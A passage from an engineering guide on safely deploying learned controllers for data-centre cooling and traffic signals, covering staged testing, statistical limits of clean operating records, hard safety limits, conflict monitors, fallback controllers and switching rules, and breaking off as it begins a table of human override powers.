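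The lack of reported failures is still weak evidence against frequent disasters at large public sites, because customers notice when a major service stops and a long outage tends to bring pressure for an explanation. It is not evidence about small sites, near misses or harm that builds up slowly, such as extra wear on chillers or longer waits at a side street.

A controller also needs a long operating record to show that failures are rare. If it runs for a time T without an event, and events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/T. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a temperature violation are therefore compatible with up to one violation every 667 hours, or about 13 a year. To show with the same confidence that harm occurs less than once in ten years, a supplier would need 30 years of operation without harm. Thirty similar plants could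 accumulate this in one year, but only if their operators recorded every failure and shared the results.

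## Testing a controller before it takes charge

An installer should learn as much as possible about a controller before it commands any equipment, because waiting for failures is slow and costly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing in stages. The installer first tests the controller on scenarios kept out of its training, then runs stress tests in a simulator, then a replay on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the site. Next comes shadow mode, in which the learned controller reads live data and logs the commands it would have sent while the existing controller runs the equipment. A small live trial follows. The learned controller takes full control only after somebody has tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller.

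*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar path for liquid-cooled supercomputers. Operators would train the controller and develop its safety limits on a digital twin of the cooling system at Frontier, then try it on a small physical test rig. They would next run it in shadow mode in a real data centre, and finally let it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. This is a plan, and all the team's published results come from the digital twin.

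The table combines the two sequences and puts data checks first. Its pass and stop conditions are suggestions, and each site needs its own figures. A controller that meets a stop condition should go back to the earliest stage that could have caught the fault.

| Stage | Can show | Cannot show | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Bad sensors, wrong units, commands that never varied | How the controller will act | Every input has a known unit, range and maximum age | Unexplained jump or gap in a reading behind a safety limit |
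| Simulation | Behaviour in many conditions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator leaves out | Matches or beats well-tuned conventional control in conditions kept out of training | Breach of a safety limit, or clearly worse than existing control in a condition the site expects |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether real equipment accepts commands in time, and what follows a failed link | How drivers, air and water respond | Every fault caused on purpose ends in a safe state | An illegal command takes effect, or a fault goes unnoticed |
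| Shadow mode | Handling of live data; disagreements with the existing controller | Results of commands that nobody carried out | No illegal commands; engineers can explain every large disagreement | Illegal command, or old data treated as current |
| Limited live control | Real effects on part of the site | Rare events, other seasons, the whole site | At least as good as existing control in matched conditions | Breach of a safety limit, or a failed return to the old controller |
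| Full control | Performance across the site and the seasons | Events too rare for the length of the record | A full year within the safety limits | As above, or conditions outside the tested range |

### Checking the data and the model

Luo and colleagues made a checklist of the data faults they found at their first site, which let them examine the second site's data much more quickly. But a model trained on clean data can still be useless. Their early models made predictions that did not depend on some of the commands, and the usual measure of quality, the average squared difference between predictions and records, did not reveal this.

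Suppose the old controller always ran one chiller at a load of 200 tons, and the plant then drew 150 kW. A model that uses only the load predicts 150 kW, which matches every row of the log at that load. If running a second chiller would raise the draw to 190 kW, the model's prediction for two chillers is 40 kW too low. The log has no rows with two chillers running at that load, so this error isn't included in the model's average error. Testing on a held-out part of the log doesn't help, because that part has no such rows either.

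Luo and colleagues wrote tests for their model similar to software unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program by itself. They took a recorded state of the plant, changed only one command, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change engineers would expect. One test started with the chillers set to 42 °F and moved the setpoint half a degree up or down. The expected effects came from the engineers' knowledge and from the logs. To find the effect of the number of chillers, for example, the team compared only hours with similar outdoor conditions, so that weather would not distort the result.

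They collected a few dozen such relationships and generated many tests from them automatically. The score for each test was

|predicted change − expected change| / scale

where the scale puts different quantities on a common footing. With a scale of 40 kW in the example above, a model that ignores the second chiller scores 1, and a model that predicts a rise of 30 kW scores 0.25. The average score became the main criterion for putting a new model into service. Luo and colleagues had no time to compare versions on the plant itself, since each would have had to run through a wide range of weather.

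An average can hide one bad result. If 29 relationships score 0.1 and the one for water temperature scores 1, the average is only 0.13. Any relationship that a safety limit depends on should therefore have its own pass mark. The tests also cover only effects that engineers already know about, and changing one command at a time can miss a harmful combination of commands.

Ullah and colleagues note that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of energy savings, even if it is correct.

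### Simulation in unfamiliar conditions

Kwesiga and colleagues tested how their junction controller performs when traffic differs from the training data. They trained one version, Model I, on a single demand pattern, A, and another, Model II, on patterns A, B and C. Each pattern sets how many vehicles travel between each pair of arms. They then tested both models on A and on three new patterns. They compared the models with actuated control, which they re-optimised for each test pattern. This made the comparison demanding, because they did not adjust the learned controllers in the same way.

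The table shows how much each test pattern differs from the nearest pattern in a model's training, on a scale where 0 means identical.

| Test pattern | Nearest for Model I | Nearest for Model II | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Both models cut delay on every movement, by 11 to 32% |
| E | 0.22 | 0.21 | Both beat actuated control on most movements, but not westbound through traffic |
| F | 0.46 | 0.35 | Model II much better than Model I on the busier turns and side-street through traffic |
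| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | Model I worse than actuated control on eastbound through and left-turning traffic; Model II better on most movements |

Varied training clearly helped, and it did not noticeably worsen performance on pattern A. Model II took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle, compared with fewer than 500 for Model I. Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that Model II consistently beats actuated control even when demand is highly dissimilar, but their results do not fully support this. On pattern D, Model II slightly increased the delay for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. It was also never tested on a pattern as unfamiliar as the one on which Model I failed, because pattern B is fairly close to D. Patterns D and F are nearly alike (0.10 apart), so the three new patterns provide little more variety than two would. All the tests kept demand between 50 and 105% of the junction's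 capacity, and none included a failed sensor.

A buyer should ask how much each test condition differed from the closest training condition, and whether conditions at the site could differ more. Randomising the training conditions can narrow the gap. Huang and colleagues multiplied each turning movement's share of traffic by a random factor at the start of every training run, then rescaled the shares to add up to one. In light traffic, which was not included in training, this cut average travel time from 130 to 124 seconds, compared with 129 seconds under the fixed-time plan.

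A street differs from a simulator in more than traffic demand. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained signal controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in an altered one. They separately changed what the controller could detect, how the signals carried out its commands, how vehicles moved, and what counted as success. Performance fell in all four cases, and it fell most when commands were delayed. In that test, the controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but each command took 20 to 60 seconds to take effect.

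Controllers recovered most of that loss when they predicted the traffic at the moment a command would take effect, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds throughout. Training with the delay but without the prediction helped much less. For changes in sensing, vehicle behaviour and goals, no remedy worked on every network, and when detectors failed, even the best remedy tended to make performance worse. An installer should therefore measure the real delay between sending a command and the lamp changing, put it into the simulator, and test any remedy on the site's own road layout. The second environment was still a simulation, without pedestrians and mostly with one kind of change at a time, so the results cannot predict the delay on a real street.

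The pass mark also has to cover every goal, because a test of energy use alone can favour a controller that often lets the servers leave their temperature range. In one of Naug and colleagues' simulations, a learned controller cut the cooling towers' power from 237 to 208 kW but kept the servers in range only 45% of the time, against 77% under conventional rules. The same design trained with a different algorithm kept them in range 79% of the time but used 246 kW.

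*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a process for data centres that filters candidate policies by energy savings and service limits, then uses a digital twin to pick the best. The chosen policy may have scored best partly because of errors in the twin, so it needs another test in conditions, or on a model, that were not used to choose it.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal rule for deciding, after simulation, whether a policy should take charge. The operator first writes a "contract" that states the expected range of conditions, the highest acceptable chance of failure and the fallback controller. A program then predicts the policy's chance of failure and adds a margin based on its past errors with other policies. If the limit is 5%, the program approves a policy with a prediction of 2% and a margin of 1 point. If the margin is 4 points, the total exceeds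 the limit, so the program abstains and the fallback controller stays in charge. If the prediction itself is 7%, the program rejects the policy.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best rival method. When conditions moved 30% away from the contract, the figure rose to 19.4%, but regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only relative to the simulator, and recommend shadow mode as well. The option to abstain is useful even without the statistics, because staff are under pressure to pass a doubtful controller when the only choices are pass and fail.

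### Real equipment on a test bench

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control equipment to simulated traffic or a simulated cooling plant. Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends this for signals because ordinary simulators may lack the advanced functions of real controllers, and because mistakes do less harm in a laboratory than on the street.

In *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) connected control programs to a commercial signal controller. Their software checks each requested pair of phases for conflicts, sends the request, and monitors the lamps until they match it. Until then it drops any new request, so a policy built on the assumption that every command takes effect would lose track of the signals' actual state. If the lamps fail to match in time, the controller stops responding, or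 the simulation falls behind real time, the software sends no more commands until somebody starts a recovery. This is suitable for a test bench, but a controller on a street would also need a fallback that keeps the signals running.

The checks themselves need testing. Zhang and colleagues publish a table of zeros and ones for spotting conflicts and state that a 1 marks a conflicting pair, but the ones mark the eight pairs of phases that may safely run together. This is probably a mistake in the write-up. An installer who followed it literally would block every legal pair and admit illegal ones. Eight phases make only 28 pairs, so a bench test can try them all and confirm that the equipment accepts the eight safe pairs and refuses the other 20.

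A bench test can also show whether the software keeps up. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran roadside sensors, a commercial signal controller and a program that repairs corrupted sensor data together for 9.16 hours. Processing took about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, and the system never recommended anything outside the permitted plan. A decision was available in 99.79% of the 32,389 one-second cycles, which leaves about 68 without one. Missed seconds scattered through the test would hardly matter, but a single 68-second gap could last most of a signal cycle, so a test report should also give the longest gap.

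*Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) concludes from a bench test that MaxPressure can run safely on North American signal hardware. Because the traffic was simulated, the test is evidence about the controller cabinet, but not about cameras that miss vehicles or how drivers respond to unfamiliar timings.

### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode is the first test on the site's own live data. It can expose missing readings, late decisions, illegal commands and limits that are too tight. It can't show how the plant would respond to the learned controller, because the plant responds only to the existing one. If the existing controller sets the chilled water to 45 °F and the learned one would have chosen 47 °F, the log records the energy use at 45 °F. Engineers can only predict whether 47 °F would have saved energy or overheated a room.

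The problem grows with each step. After an hour at 47 °F the plant would be in a different state, but the learned controller keeps receiving readings from a plant at 45 °F. It never has to deal with the effects of its earlier choices, so small errors can't build up as they might in live use. At a junction, the log can also exaggerate disagreement. If the learned controller calls for a green light on a side street and the existing controller doesn't give one, the queue stays there and the learned controller repeats the request every five seconds. The log then records a single disagreement 12 times in a minute.

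When both controllers agree, the log shows the result of the learned controller's choice. But installing the learned controller would change nothing at those moments, so looking only at them does not solve the problem.

Each extra month in shadow mode is less useful than the last. It is better to run shadow mode until it has covered events such as a very hot day, a lost data link and a maintenance visit, and then move on to a small live trial.

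### Making a live comparison fair

Live control should start on a part of the site where a mistake would do little harm, with staff present and the old controller ready to take over. Comparing the learned controller with the old one can still mislead if they run under different conditions. For example, a learned cooling controller could use 10% less power than the old one in both hot and cool weather, but a comparison of their average power use would understate that saving if the learned controller happened to run on more of the hot days.

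| | Old controller | Share of its hours | Learned controller | Share of its hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool weather | 100 kW | 70% | 90 kW | 30% |
| Hot weather | 200 kW | 30% | 180 kW | 70% |
| Plain average | 130 kW | | 153 kW | |

In the example, the plain averages make the learned controller look 18% worse, when it actually saves 10%. Matching by weather would recover the true saving. BCOOLER's trial guards against such misleading averages by alternating the controllers daily and comparing matched hours. Because a week has an odd number of days, alternation gives each controller every weekday once a fortnight.

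The matching conditions should be things the controller cannot change. Outdoor temperature is suitable, but the length of the queue at a junction is not, because the controller is meant to shorten queues. Comparing only moments with equal queues would leave out much of the benefit the trial was meant to measure. Time of day and traffic arriving from well upstream are better choices.

Excluding the first two hours after each handover, as Luo and colleagues did, removes about 8% of the data. Otherwise, a controller that took over when the water was already very cold could run the chillers gently for a while and appear efficient. The excluded hours should still count in the safety record, since changing controllers is itself risky.

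### How much a clean record proves

The limit of 13 violations a year for Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 clean hours assumes that violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. With T at 2,000, λ is about 0.0015 per hour, or 13 a year. A stricter target needs a proportionally longer trial, and a single violation lengthens it by more than half, because λT must then reach 4.74 instead of 3.

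| Target: at most one violation per | Time needed with none | Compared with 2,000 hours | Time needed with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 3 months | 1.1 times | 4.7 months |
| Year | 3 years | 13 times | 4.7 years |
| Ten years | 30 years | 131 times | 47 years |

Neither assumption holds fully. Hours are not independent, since a heat wave or a stuck sensor can cause violations for many hours in a row. The limit is therefore better read as 13 episodes a year, each of which may last for hours. If trouble depends on conditions that persist for a week at a time, the trial contains only about 12 independent weeks, and the limit becomes 11 or 12 weeks with violations per year. Jang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulations. When the data were correlated over time, the share of wrong approvals was 8.2%, and handling the data in blocks reduced it to 6.1%.

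Conditions also change as seasons pass and servers are replaced, and a controller that retrains daily is slightly different each day. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours also mix partial with full control. The two full-control runs total 79 hours, which on their own would be consistent with as many as one violation every 26 hours. Li and colleagues' run of 9.16 hours without an out-of-plan recommendation is consistent with as many as one every three hours, although it contains more than 32,000 cycles.

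Testers can avoid part of this problem by causing faults deliberately. Suppose they disconnect a sensor 100 times, in varied conditions, and the plant reaches a safe state every time. The 95% upper limit on the chance of an unsafe response is then about 3%. If that sensor fails twice a year in normal operation, an unsafe response should occur no more than about once in 17 years. Collecting the same evidence from normal operation would take half a century, whereas the deliberate tests might take a few weeks. The calculation covers only that fault, and only if the staged failures resemble real ones. A sensor that drifts by 2 °F needs its own test, because disconnecting a sensor does not reproduce drift.

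## Hard limits, backup controllers and the switch between them

Testing cannot find every fault in a learned controller, so the equipment around it has to keep people and machines safe when the controller gives wrong commands. This requires hard limits that no learned component can change, a simpler backup controller, and a reliable way to switch to it.

### Limits that the learned controller cannot change

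At a junction, the most important limits are the times that protect people who are already on the road. Take a level approach at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) to a junction 20 metres wide, with the usual reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 3.05 m/s² (10 ft/s²):

yellow = 1 + 13.9 / (2 × 3.05) = 3.3 seconds

red clearance = (20 + 6) / 13.9 = 1.9 seconds

pedestrian clearance = 20 / 1.07 = 19 seconds

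The National Academies give 6 metres as a typical vehicle length, and the walking speed of 1.07 m/s is 3.5 feet per second.

Choosing the inputs takes some judgement. Arizona DOT (2019) treats 8 and 12 ft/s² as the lower and upper limits for deceleration, which at this speed give yellows of 3.8 and 2.9 seconds. It adds that drivers in large cities typically brake harder than those in smaller towns. The formula in Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guideline for Yellow Change Interval and All Red Clearance* adjusts the deceleration for slope, and a 5% downhill slope lengthens the yellow here to 3.7 seconds.

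Checking only that a yellow falls within a general range is too loose. Florida DOT cites federal bounds of 3 to 6 seconds, so software that enforced only those would accept 3.0 seconds at this junction. A driver 44 metres from the stop line when the yellow began would then need 45.5 metres to stop but would cover only 42 metres before the red. A longer yellow is not automatically safer, because FHWA warns that drivers may treat it as extra green. Engineers should calculate a value for each approach and store it in the local controller, where the learned controller has no permission to change it.

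These times also determine how quickly a junction can respond to a new command. If pedestrians have just received a walk signal, about 31 seconds (7 + 19 + 3.3 + 1.9) must pass before the cross street can get a green. According to FHWA, some agencies count the yellow as part of the pedestrian clearance, which would shorten the wait to about 28 seconds. The learned controller's software has to follow the same convention as the local controller.

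A chiller plant's limits are harder to write down, because individually acceptable values can combine into an unsafe command. At one of the sites where Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER, the controller could set a chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 and 11 °C) and had to keep at least one cooling tower and one pump of each kind running. It could run zero to three chillers in ordinary cooling and zero to three in free cooling. Zero is sensible for the mode not in use, but zero for both would stop the cooling. Separate ranges can't rule that out, so the plant also needs a rule about the combination.

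### The conflict monitor and flashing red

Limits inside a signal controller do not help if the controller breaks or a wiring fault lights the wrong lamp. A separate device, the conflict monitor, therefore checks the voltage at the terminals that feed the lamps to detect greens, yellows or walk signals that should never be on together.

Eberle Design's *NSM-3E NEMA TS-1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017) gives reaction times for a monitor built to TS 1, a standard from NEMA, the American electrical manufacturers' association. The monitor ignores a conflict that lasts less than 200 milliseconds, always reacts to one that lasts more than 450, and typically reacts after 350. A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres in 450 milliseconds. The monitor can also detect a signal with no lamp lit, but Eberle Design sets it to ignore gaps shorter than 700 milliseconds.

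According to Eberle Design, when the monitor finds a fault, it cuts power to a relay, which switches the lamps to flashing. Because the relay trips when it loses power, a dead monitor should have the same effect. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), part of California's version of the federal rules, requires an independent flasher that keeps working if somebody removes the controller, the monitor or both. A scheduled change to flashing has to wait for a suitable point in the cycle, but the monitor or a manual switch may start flashing at any time.

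Signals can flash yellow on the main road and red on the side roads, or red on every approach. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on every approach after a malfunction. This is more cautious because with flashing yellow, a side-road driver who misjudges a gap meets traffic that does not have to stop. Caltrans recommends ending an all-red flash with at least six seconds of steady red, after which the normal cycle must begin with the main road's green.

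A conflict monitor detects only a narrow range of faults. Its conflict check doesn't detect a green that lasts ten minutes, a queue that reaches the motorway or a pedestrian phase that never comes. The current standard, NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), calls the device a malfunction management unit. A city should find out whether its units also check the length of the yellow.

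### Google's eight mechanisms

Cooling plants have no single equivalent of the conflict monitor. A chiller's own cut-outs protect the chiller, not the servers. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's 2018 controller, but they don't give thresholds, delays or how often each mechanism acted. The table lists Google's mechanisms, but the assessment of what each one catches and misses is not Google's.

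| Mechanism | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which rejects actions with low confidence | Weather, loads or commands unlike the training data | Errors on which all the networks agree |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | Commands outside the limits, including ones corrupted on the way | Permitted commands that are wrong for the moment; a wrong limit entered in both places |
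| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost link or a stopped program | A stuck sensor on a working link |
| Continuous monitoring for constraint violations | A measured limit crossed for any reason | A wrong thermometer; harm without a limit, such as wear |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation while nobody is watching | Equipment that is slow to recover, such as a stopped chiller |
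| Smooth transfer | A jolt to fans, pumps or valves at handover | A fault that needs a sudden change |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Loss of the learned controller | Problems the rules share, such as a bad sensor or a broken pump |
| Human override | Faults that nobody thought to program for | Faults that develop faster than staff can notice and act |

Some of the eight mechanisms may fail together. If the monitoring, the failover and the backup rules all rely on the same thermometer, a fault in it can defeat all three. A second thermometer that only the monitoring system uses would probably add more safety than a ninth software check.

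The protection that uncertainty estimation gives depends heavily on how wide the margin is. BCOOLER, whose algorithm resembles Google's, used ten networks and a margin of one standard deviation. Even if the networks' disagreement matched their true errors, and those errors followed a normal curve, an action that only just qualified would break its limit about one time in six.

### Switching while the fallback controller can still recover

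The general design behind such systems predates learned cooling control. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple and thoroughly checked one stands by, and a small decision program switches between them. Safety depends on the simple controller and the decision program, which are much easier to verify than the complex controller. Runtime assurance is a broader term for supervising an untrusted controller while it operates.

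A shield checks each command separately and leaves the learned controller in control. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes three kinds. Masking removes unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses, as BCOOLER's filter does. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe action.

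Every version relies on the fallback controller being able to recover from wherever it takes over. Let R be the set of states from which it can keep the plant within its limits. In simplified form, the rule that Jin and colleagues use lets an action a through in state s only if

F(s, a) ⊆ R

where F(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow. It isn't enough for the present state to be within the limits, because a plant can still be within them when it is already too late to prevent a violation.

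For a rising temperature, the rule gives a threshold:

switching temperature = limit − rate of rise × (time to detect + time for the fallback to work)

In the hall with 500 kW of servers and 1,500 cubic metres of air, a 10% shortfall in cooling warms the air by at most 1.7 °C a minute. If the limit is 32 °C, a local program checks the temperature every 10 seconds, and the fallback controller's fans need two minutes to catch up, the switch has to happen by 28.3 °C. If the program checked only every five minutes, as often as BCOOLER made decisions, the threshold would be about 20 °C, which is colder than the hall normally runs. The supervising program therefore has to run much more often than the controller it supervises, and it should run on site.

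Running the hall warmer to save energy reduces this margin. Starting at 24 °C, the hall takes at least 2.6 minutes to reach the threshold, but starting at 26.5 °C it may take only 1.1 minutes.

The safeguard has to block some commands in advance because no practical temperature threshold for switching to the backup controller is low enough. If a chiller takes 12 minutes to restart, even a 10% shortfall in cooling would require a switch at about 12 °C. BCOOLER's hand-written rules blocked such commands for the number of chillers, because the chillers left running had to be enough until the two-hour limit on starts and stops allowed another change.

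That limit could also delay the fallback controller. If a chiller stopped ten minutes ago, a fallback controller that follows the same rule has to wait another 110 minutes before restarting it. The installer should decide beforehand whether a high-temperature alarm cancels the waiting time.

A shield that acts only at the last moment can also make a plant unstable. Jin and colleagues warn of oscillation at the edge of the safe region, where the learned controller keeps approaching the limit and the shield keeps pushing the plant back. Their shield checks several steps ahead and chooses a replacement action that is also good for the task. They tested it in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than a plant whose thermometers drift.

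*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proves that a shield keeps every action within its limit if every state has an acceptable fallback action. In driving simulations, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Some collisions remained, perhaps because the shield relied mostly on distance to other vehicles, an imperfect measure of danger, or because no safe action was left.

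### What starts the fallback and what ends it

During BCOOLER's trial, the rule-based controller ran the plant by default. BCOOLER's commands had no effect until an operator of the building management system turned a switch. According to an appendix by Luo and colleagues, BCOOLER was removed automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if a bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action.

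Either the researchers or Trane could also remove BCOOLER if its commands made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could return. This arrangement is sensible because it makes the controller easier to stop than to restart.

A new installation should also have triggers for old data and high uncertainty. The figures in the next table are suggestions, and each site should work out its own.

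| | Server hall | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Old or bad data | A safety reading more than 60 seconds old | Data more than 5 seconds old; a detector that reports constantly or never |
| Limit crossed | Two of three independent thermometers above 28.3 °C | Queue reaches a detector near the top of a motorway off-ramp |
| High uncertainty | Wide disagreement about even the best action for five minutes | Traffic outside the tested range for two cycles |
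| No permitted action | Switch at once | Switch at once, but finish the clearance times |
| Minimum stay in fallback | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Automatic return | 15 minutes of good data and at least 1.5 °C below the threshold | 10 minutes of good data, and at the start of a phase |
| Return only with a person's approval | After a crossed limit or a second removal in one day | After any flashing or a second removal in one day |

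Some of these signals already exist. Ohio DOT's purchasing specification *Traffic Signal Controller Material* requires controllers to monitor and log detectors that call constantly or not at all.

The uncertainty trigger should depend on the best available action, not the one the controller chose. BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, and favoured uncertain actions when it did. This deliberate exploration could set off a trigger based on the chosen action even when there is no fault.

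A standby PID loop can accumulate a large error while it has no control, which can make the transfer to it abrupt. Suppose the loop is set to 24 °C while the learned controller holds the aisle at 25 °C for eight hours. The accumulated error reaches 480 degree-minutes. If each degree-minute adds 0.5% to the fan speed, the loop will command full speed as soon as it takes over. To prevent this, the standby loop should track the fans' actual speed and start from there. It should then increase cooling quickly and reduce it slowly.

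At a junction, a smooth transfer means finishing the pedestrian clearance, yellow and red clearance before the new plan begins. Only a fault such as conflicting greens justifies skipping them.

A minimum stay on the fallback controller prevents rapid switching. Without one, the fallback controller might cool a hall to just below the threshold, the learned controller would return and slow the fans, and the temperature would soon cross the threshold again. Chiller plants need a longer stay than server halls. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their analysis as a precaution. They did not measure how long the plant took to settle, but two hours is a reasonable starting point until a site has its own measurements.

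### An order of fallback for each plant

| Step | Junction | What it needs | Server hall | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned control | Detectors, network and program | Learned control | Sensors, network and program |
| 2 | Actuated control | Local detectors | Rule-based setpoints | Building management system and its sensors |
| 3 | Fixed-time plan | Local controller and clock | PID loops at fixed, cool setpoints | A working thermometer for each unit |
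| 4 | Flashing red | Flasher and power | Fans and valves at a preset high level | Power and cold water |
| 5 | Police or temporary signs | People on site | Slow down or shut down servers | A link to the computing system |

Each fallback step relies on less equipment than the one before, but causes more delay or uses more energy. After a serious fault, the system should skip steps. For example, conflicting green signals trigger flashing red immediately, and better setpoints do little for a data hall that has lost its cold water.

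Modern American signal controllers have no separate fixed-time mode. FHWA explains that engineers create fixed-time operation by setting the maximum green to the length they want and configuring the controller to run as if every phase had constant demand. A city needs to prepare these settings in advance, since a maximum green chosen for actuated control may be too long or too short for a fixed plan.

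Traffic moves slowly under flashing red signals, but a junction can run that way for hours. A server hall has no equivalent fallback while its servers are on. If the hall can't remove the heat, an operator or an automatic system has to shut the servers down. NVIDIA describes preset rules for leaks in liquid-cooled halls, with templates that range from one device to a whole building, depending on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. Rules like these should override the learned controller, which also needs to receive data on which valves they have closed. Otherwise its model will predict cooling that is no longer available.

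Suppose the same hall starts with 450 kW of servers and an air temperature of 25 °C. The load rises to 500 kW just as the learned controller's data link fails. The controller still has the old readings, so it doesn't change the fan speed.

| Time | Event | Highest possible air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Load rises and the link fails | 25.0 °C |
| 1:00 | Readings reach their maximum age | 26.7 °C |
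| 1:10 | The local program's next check finds them too old; PID loops take over at the current fan speed | 26.9 °C |
| 3:10 | The fans catch up with the heat | 28.6 °C |
| 31:10 | The learned controller may return, if the link has worked for 15 minutes and the temperature has fallen far enough | Close to 25 °C |

The hall briefly exceeds the recommended 27 °C but stays well below 32 °C. The calculation assumes that the shortfall shrinks steadily during the two minutes the fans need. Like the earlier estimates for this hall, it also assumes that the air absorbs all the surplus heat.

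This fault is worse if a broken relay keeps sending the old readings with new time stamps. Because the data then look fresh, the first trigger comes after two minutes, when the independent thermometers reach 28.3 °C. The temperature could peak at about 30.3 °C. Without those thermometers, it could pass 32 °C after a little over four minutes, while the learned controller was still receiving a reading of 25 °C.

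### False alarms and the cost of frequent fallback

A single thermometer is a poor trigger, because one bad reading can remove the controller for no reason. Suppose each of three thermometers has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the switch requires two of them to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and so does the chance of missing a real problem. These figures hold only if the thermometers fail independently. If a technician calibrated all three with the same faulty instrument, they could all be wrong together.

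Uncertainty triggers are harder to get right. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested one on a simulated electricity distribution network. When the trigger used its largest group of networks, its uncertainty score could catch about 95% of abnormal days while flagging about 6% of normal ones. At those rates, a site with five abnormal days a year would get about 5 correct alarms and 21 false ones. With about four in five alarms false, staff may raise the threshold or turn the trigger off.

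In the same study, Zhang measured how often the fallback controller, a conventional optimiser, had to take over. To set the uncertainty threshold for switching, Zhang collected critical states, in which the learned controller performed clearly worse than a reference policy, and ranked them by uncertainty. The stricter threshold missed the 10% of these states with the lowest uncertainty. With it, the fallback controller acted in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost in the critical states. A looser threshold, which missed 20%, reduced fallback to 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of that cost. The test episodes seem to have been mostly abnormal days, so fallback should be rarer in normal operation.

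In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, Jang and colleagues report fallback in 11.4% of episodes for their method, compared with 20.2% for a method based on disagreement among networks and 28.6% for a cautious form of model-predictive control. Each figure equals the share of policies on which the method reached no firm decision. The figures therefore appear to measure how often a method is undecided before a controller takes charge, and they may be a poor guide to how often a running controller would lose control to the fallback.

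Both studies were done in simulation and in other industries. Luo and colleagues list the conditions that could remove BCOOLER from control but not how often this happened, and Gamble and Gao don't report the number of removals at Google's plants. A buyer should ask the supplier for its log of removals, with the cause and duration of each.

The cost of fallback grows with its frequency. Tomashevskiy shows that if a shield acts with a probability of at most η at each step, and each intervention changes the reward by at most Δ, the total discounted change is at most

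ηΔ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Halving the frequency therefore halves this limit.

A chiller plant also loses savings while it settles after the learned controller returns. Suppose the controller saves 10%, each removal lasts two hours, and the plant then needs another two hours to settle. If those four hours bring no saving, one removal a day reduces the overall saving to 8.3%, and three a day reduce it to 5%. If removals become frequent enough, the site would do better to run the fallback controller permanently and find out what keeps going wrong.

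### Backups that decay

When a fallback controller rarely runs, nobody notices if it stops working. A fixed-time plan becomes outdated as traffic changes. PID loops keep the tuning that suited older servers, and a detector that only the actuated fallback uses can stay broken for months. Staff also forget how to run the plant without the learned controller.

Regular tests limit this hidden risk. If a backup breaks down without warning once every ten years on average, and staff test it every T years and repair it at once, the chance that it is broken when needed is about T/20. Annual tests give 5% and monthly tests 0.4%. After ten years without a test, the chance that it has failed is 63%. Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) recommends testing each malfunction management unit at least once a year. A fallback controller needs more frequent tests, since traffic, server loads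 and equipment can change a lot within a year.

BCOOLER's trial tested its fallback controller thoroughly as a side effect, because the rule-based controller ran the plant every second day. Few operators would give up half the savings for this testing, but running the fallback one day in 14 would reduce a 10% saving only to about 9.3%. Some of those days should be hot or busy, because a backup that works on a mild night may still fail on a summer afternoon.

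The tests should also start from conditions that the learned controller creates. It may leave the condenser water colder than the old rules would, as BCOOLER sometimes did, or it may run a server hall with warmer air and slower fans than PID loops would. A fallback controller that works well from its usual conditions could still have trouble taking over from these.

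## When a human operator should be able to override

An automatic switch to a fallback controller deals only with faults that somebody foresaw. People can deal with some of the others if they can override the learned controller, which means replacing, blocking or ending its commands. Overrides can also make matters worse, so an installer has to decide which ones to allow, who may use them and what limits apply.

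### Five kinds of override

"Override" covers five powers with quite different risks. In the table, "AI mode" means that the learned controller is commanding the equipment.

| Power | Example | Who could hold it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An engineer accepts a new signal plan before it takes effect | Traffic engineer; plant operator on shift | Approval becomes a habit |
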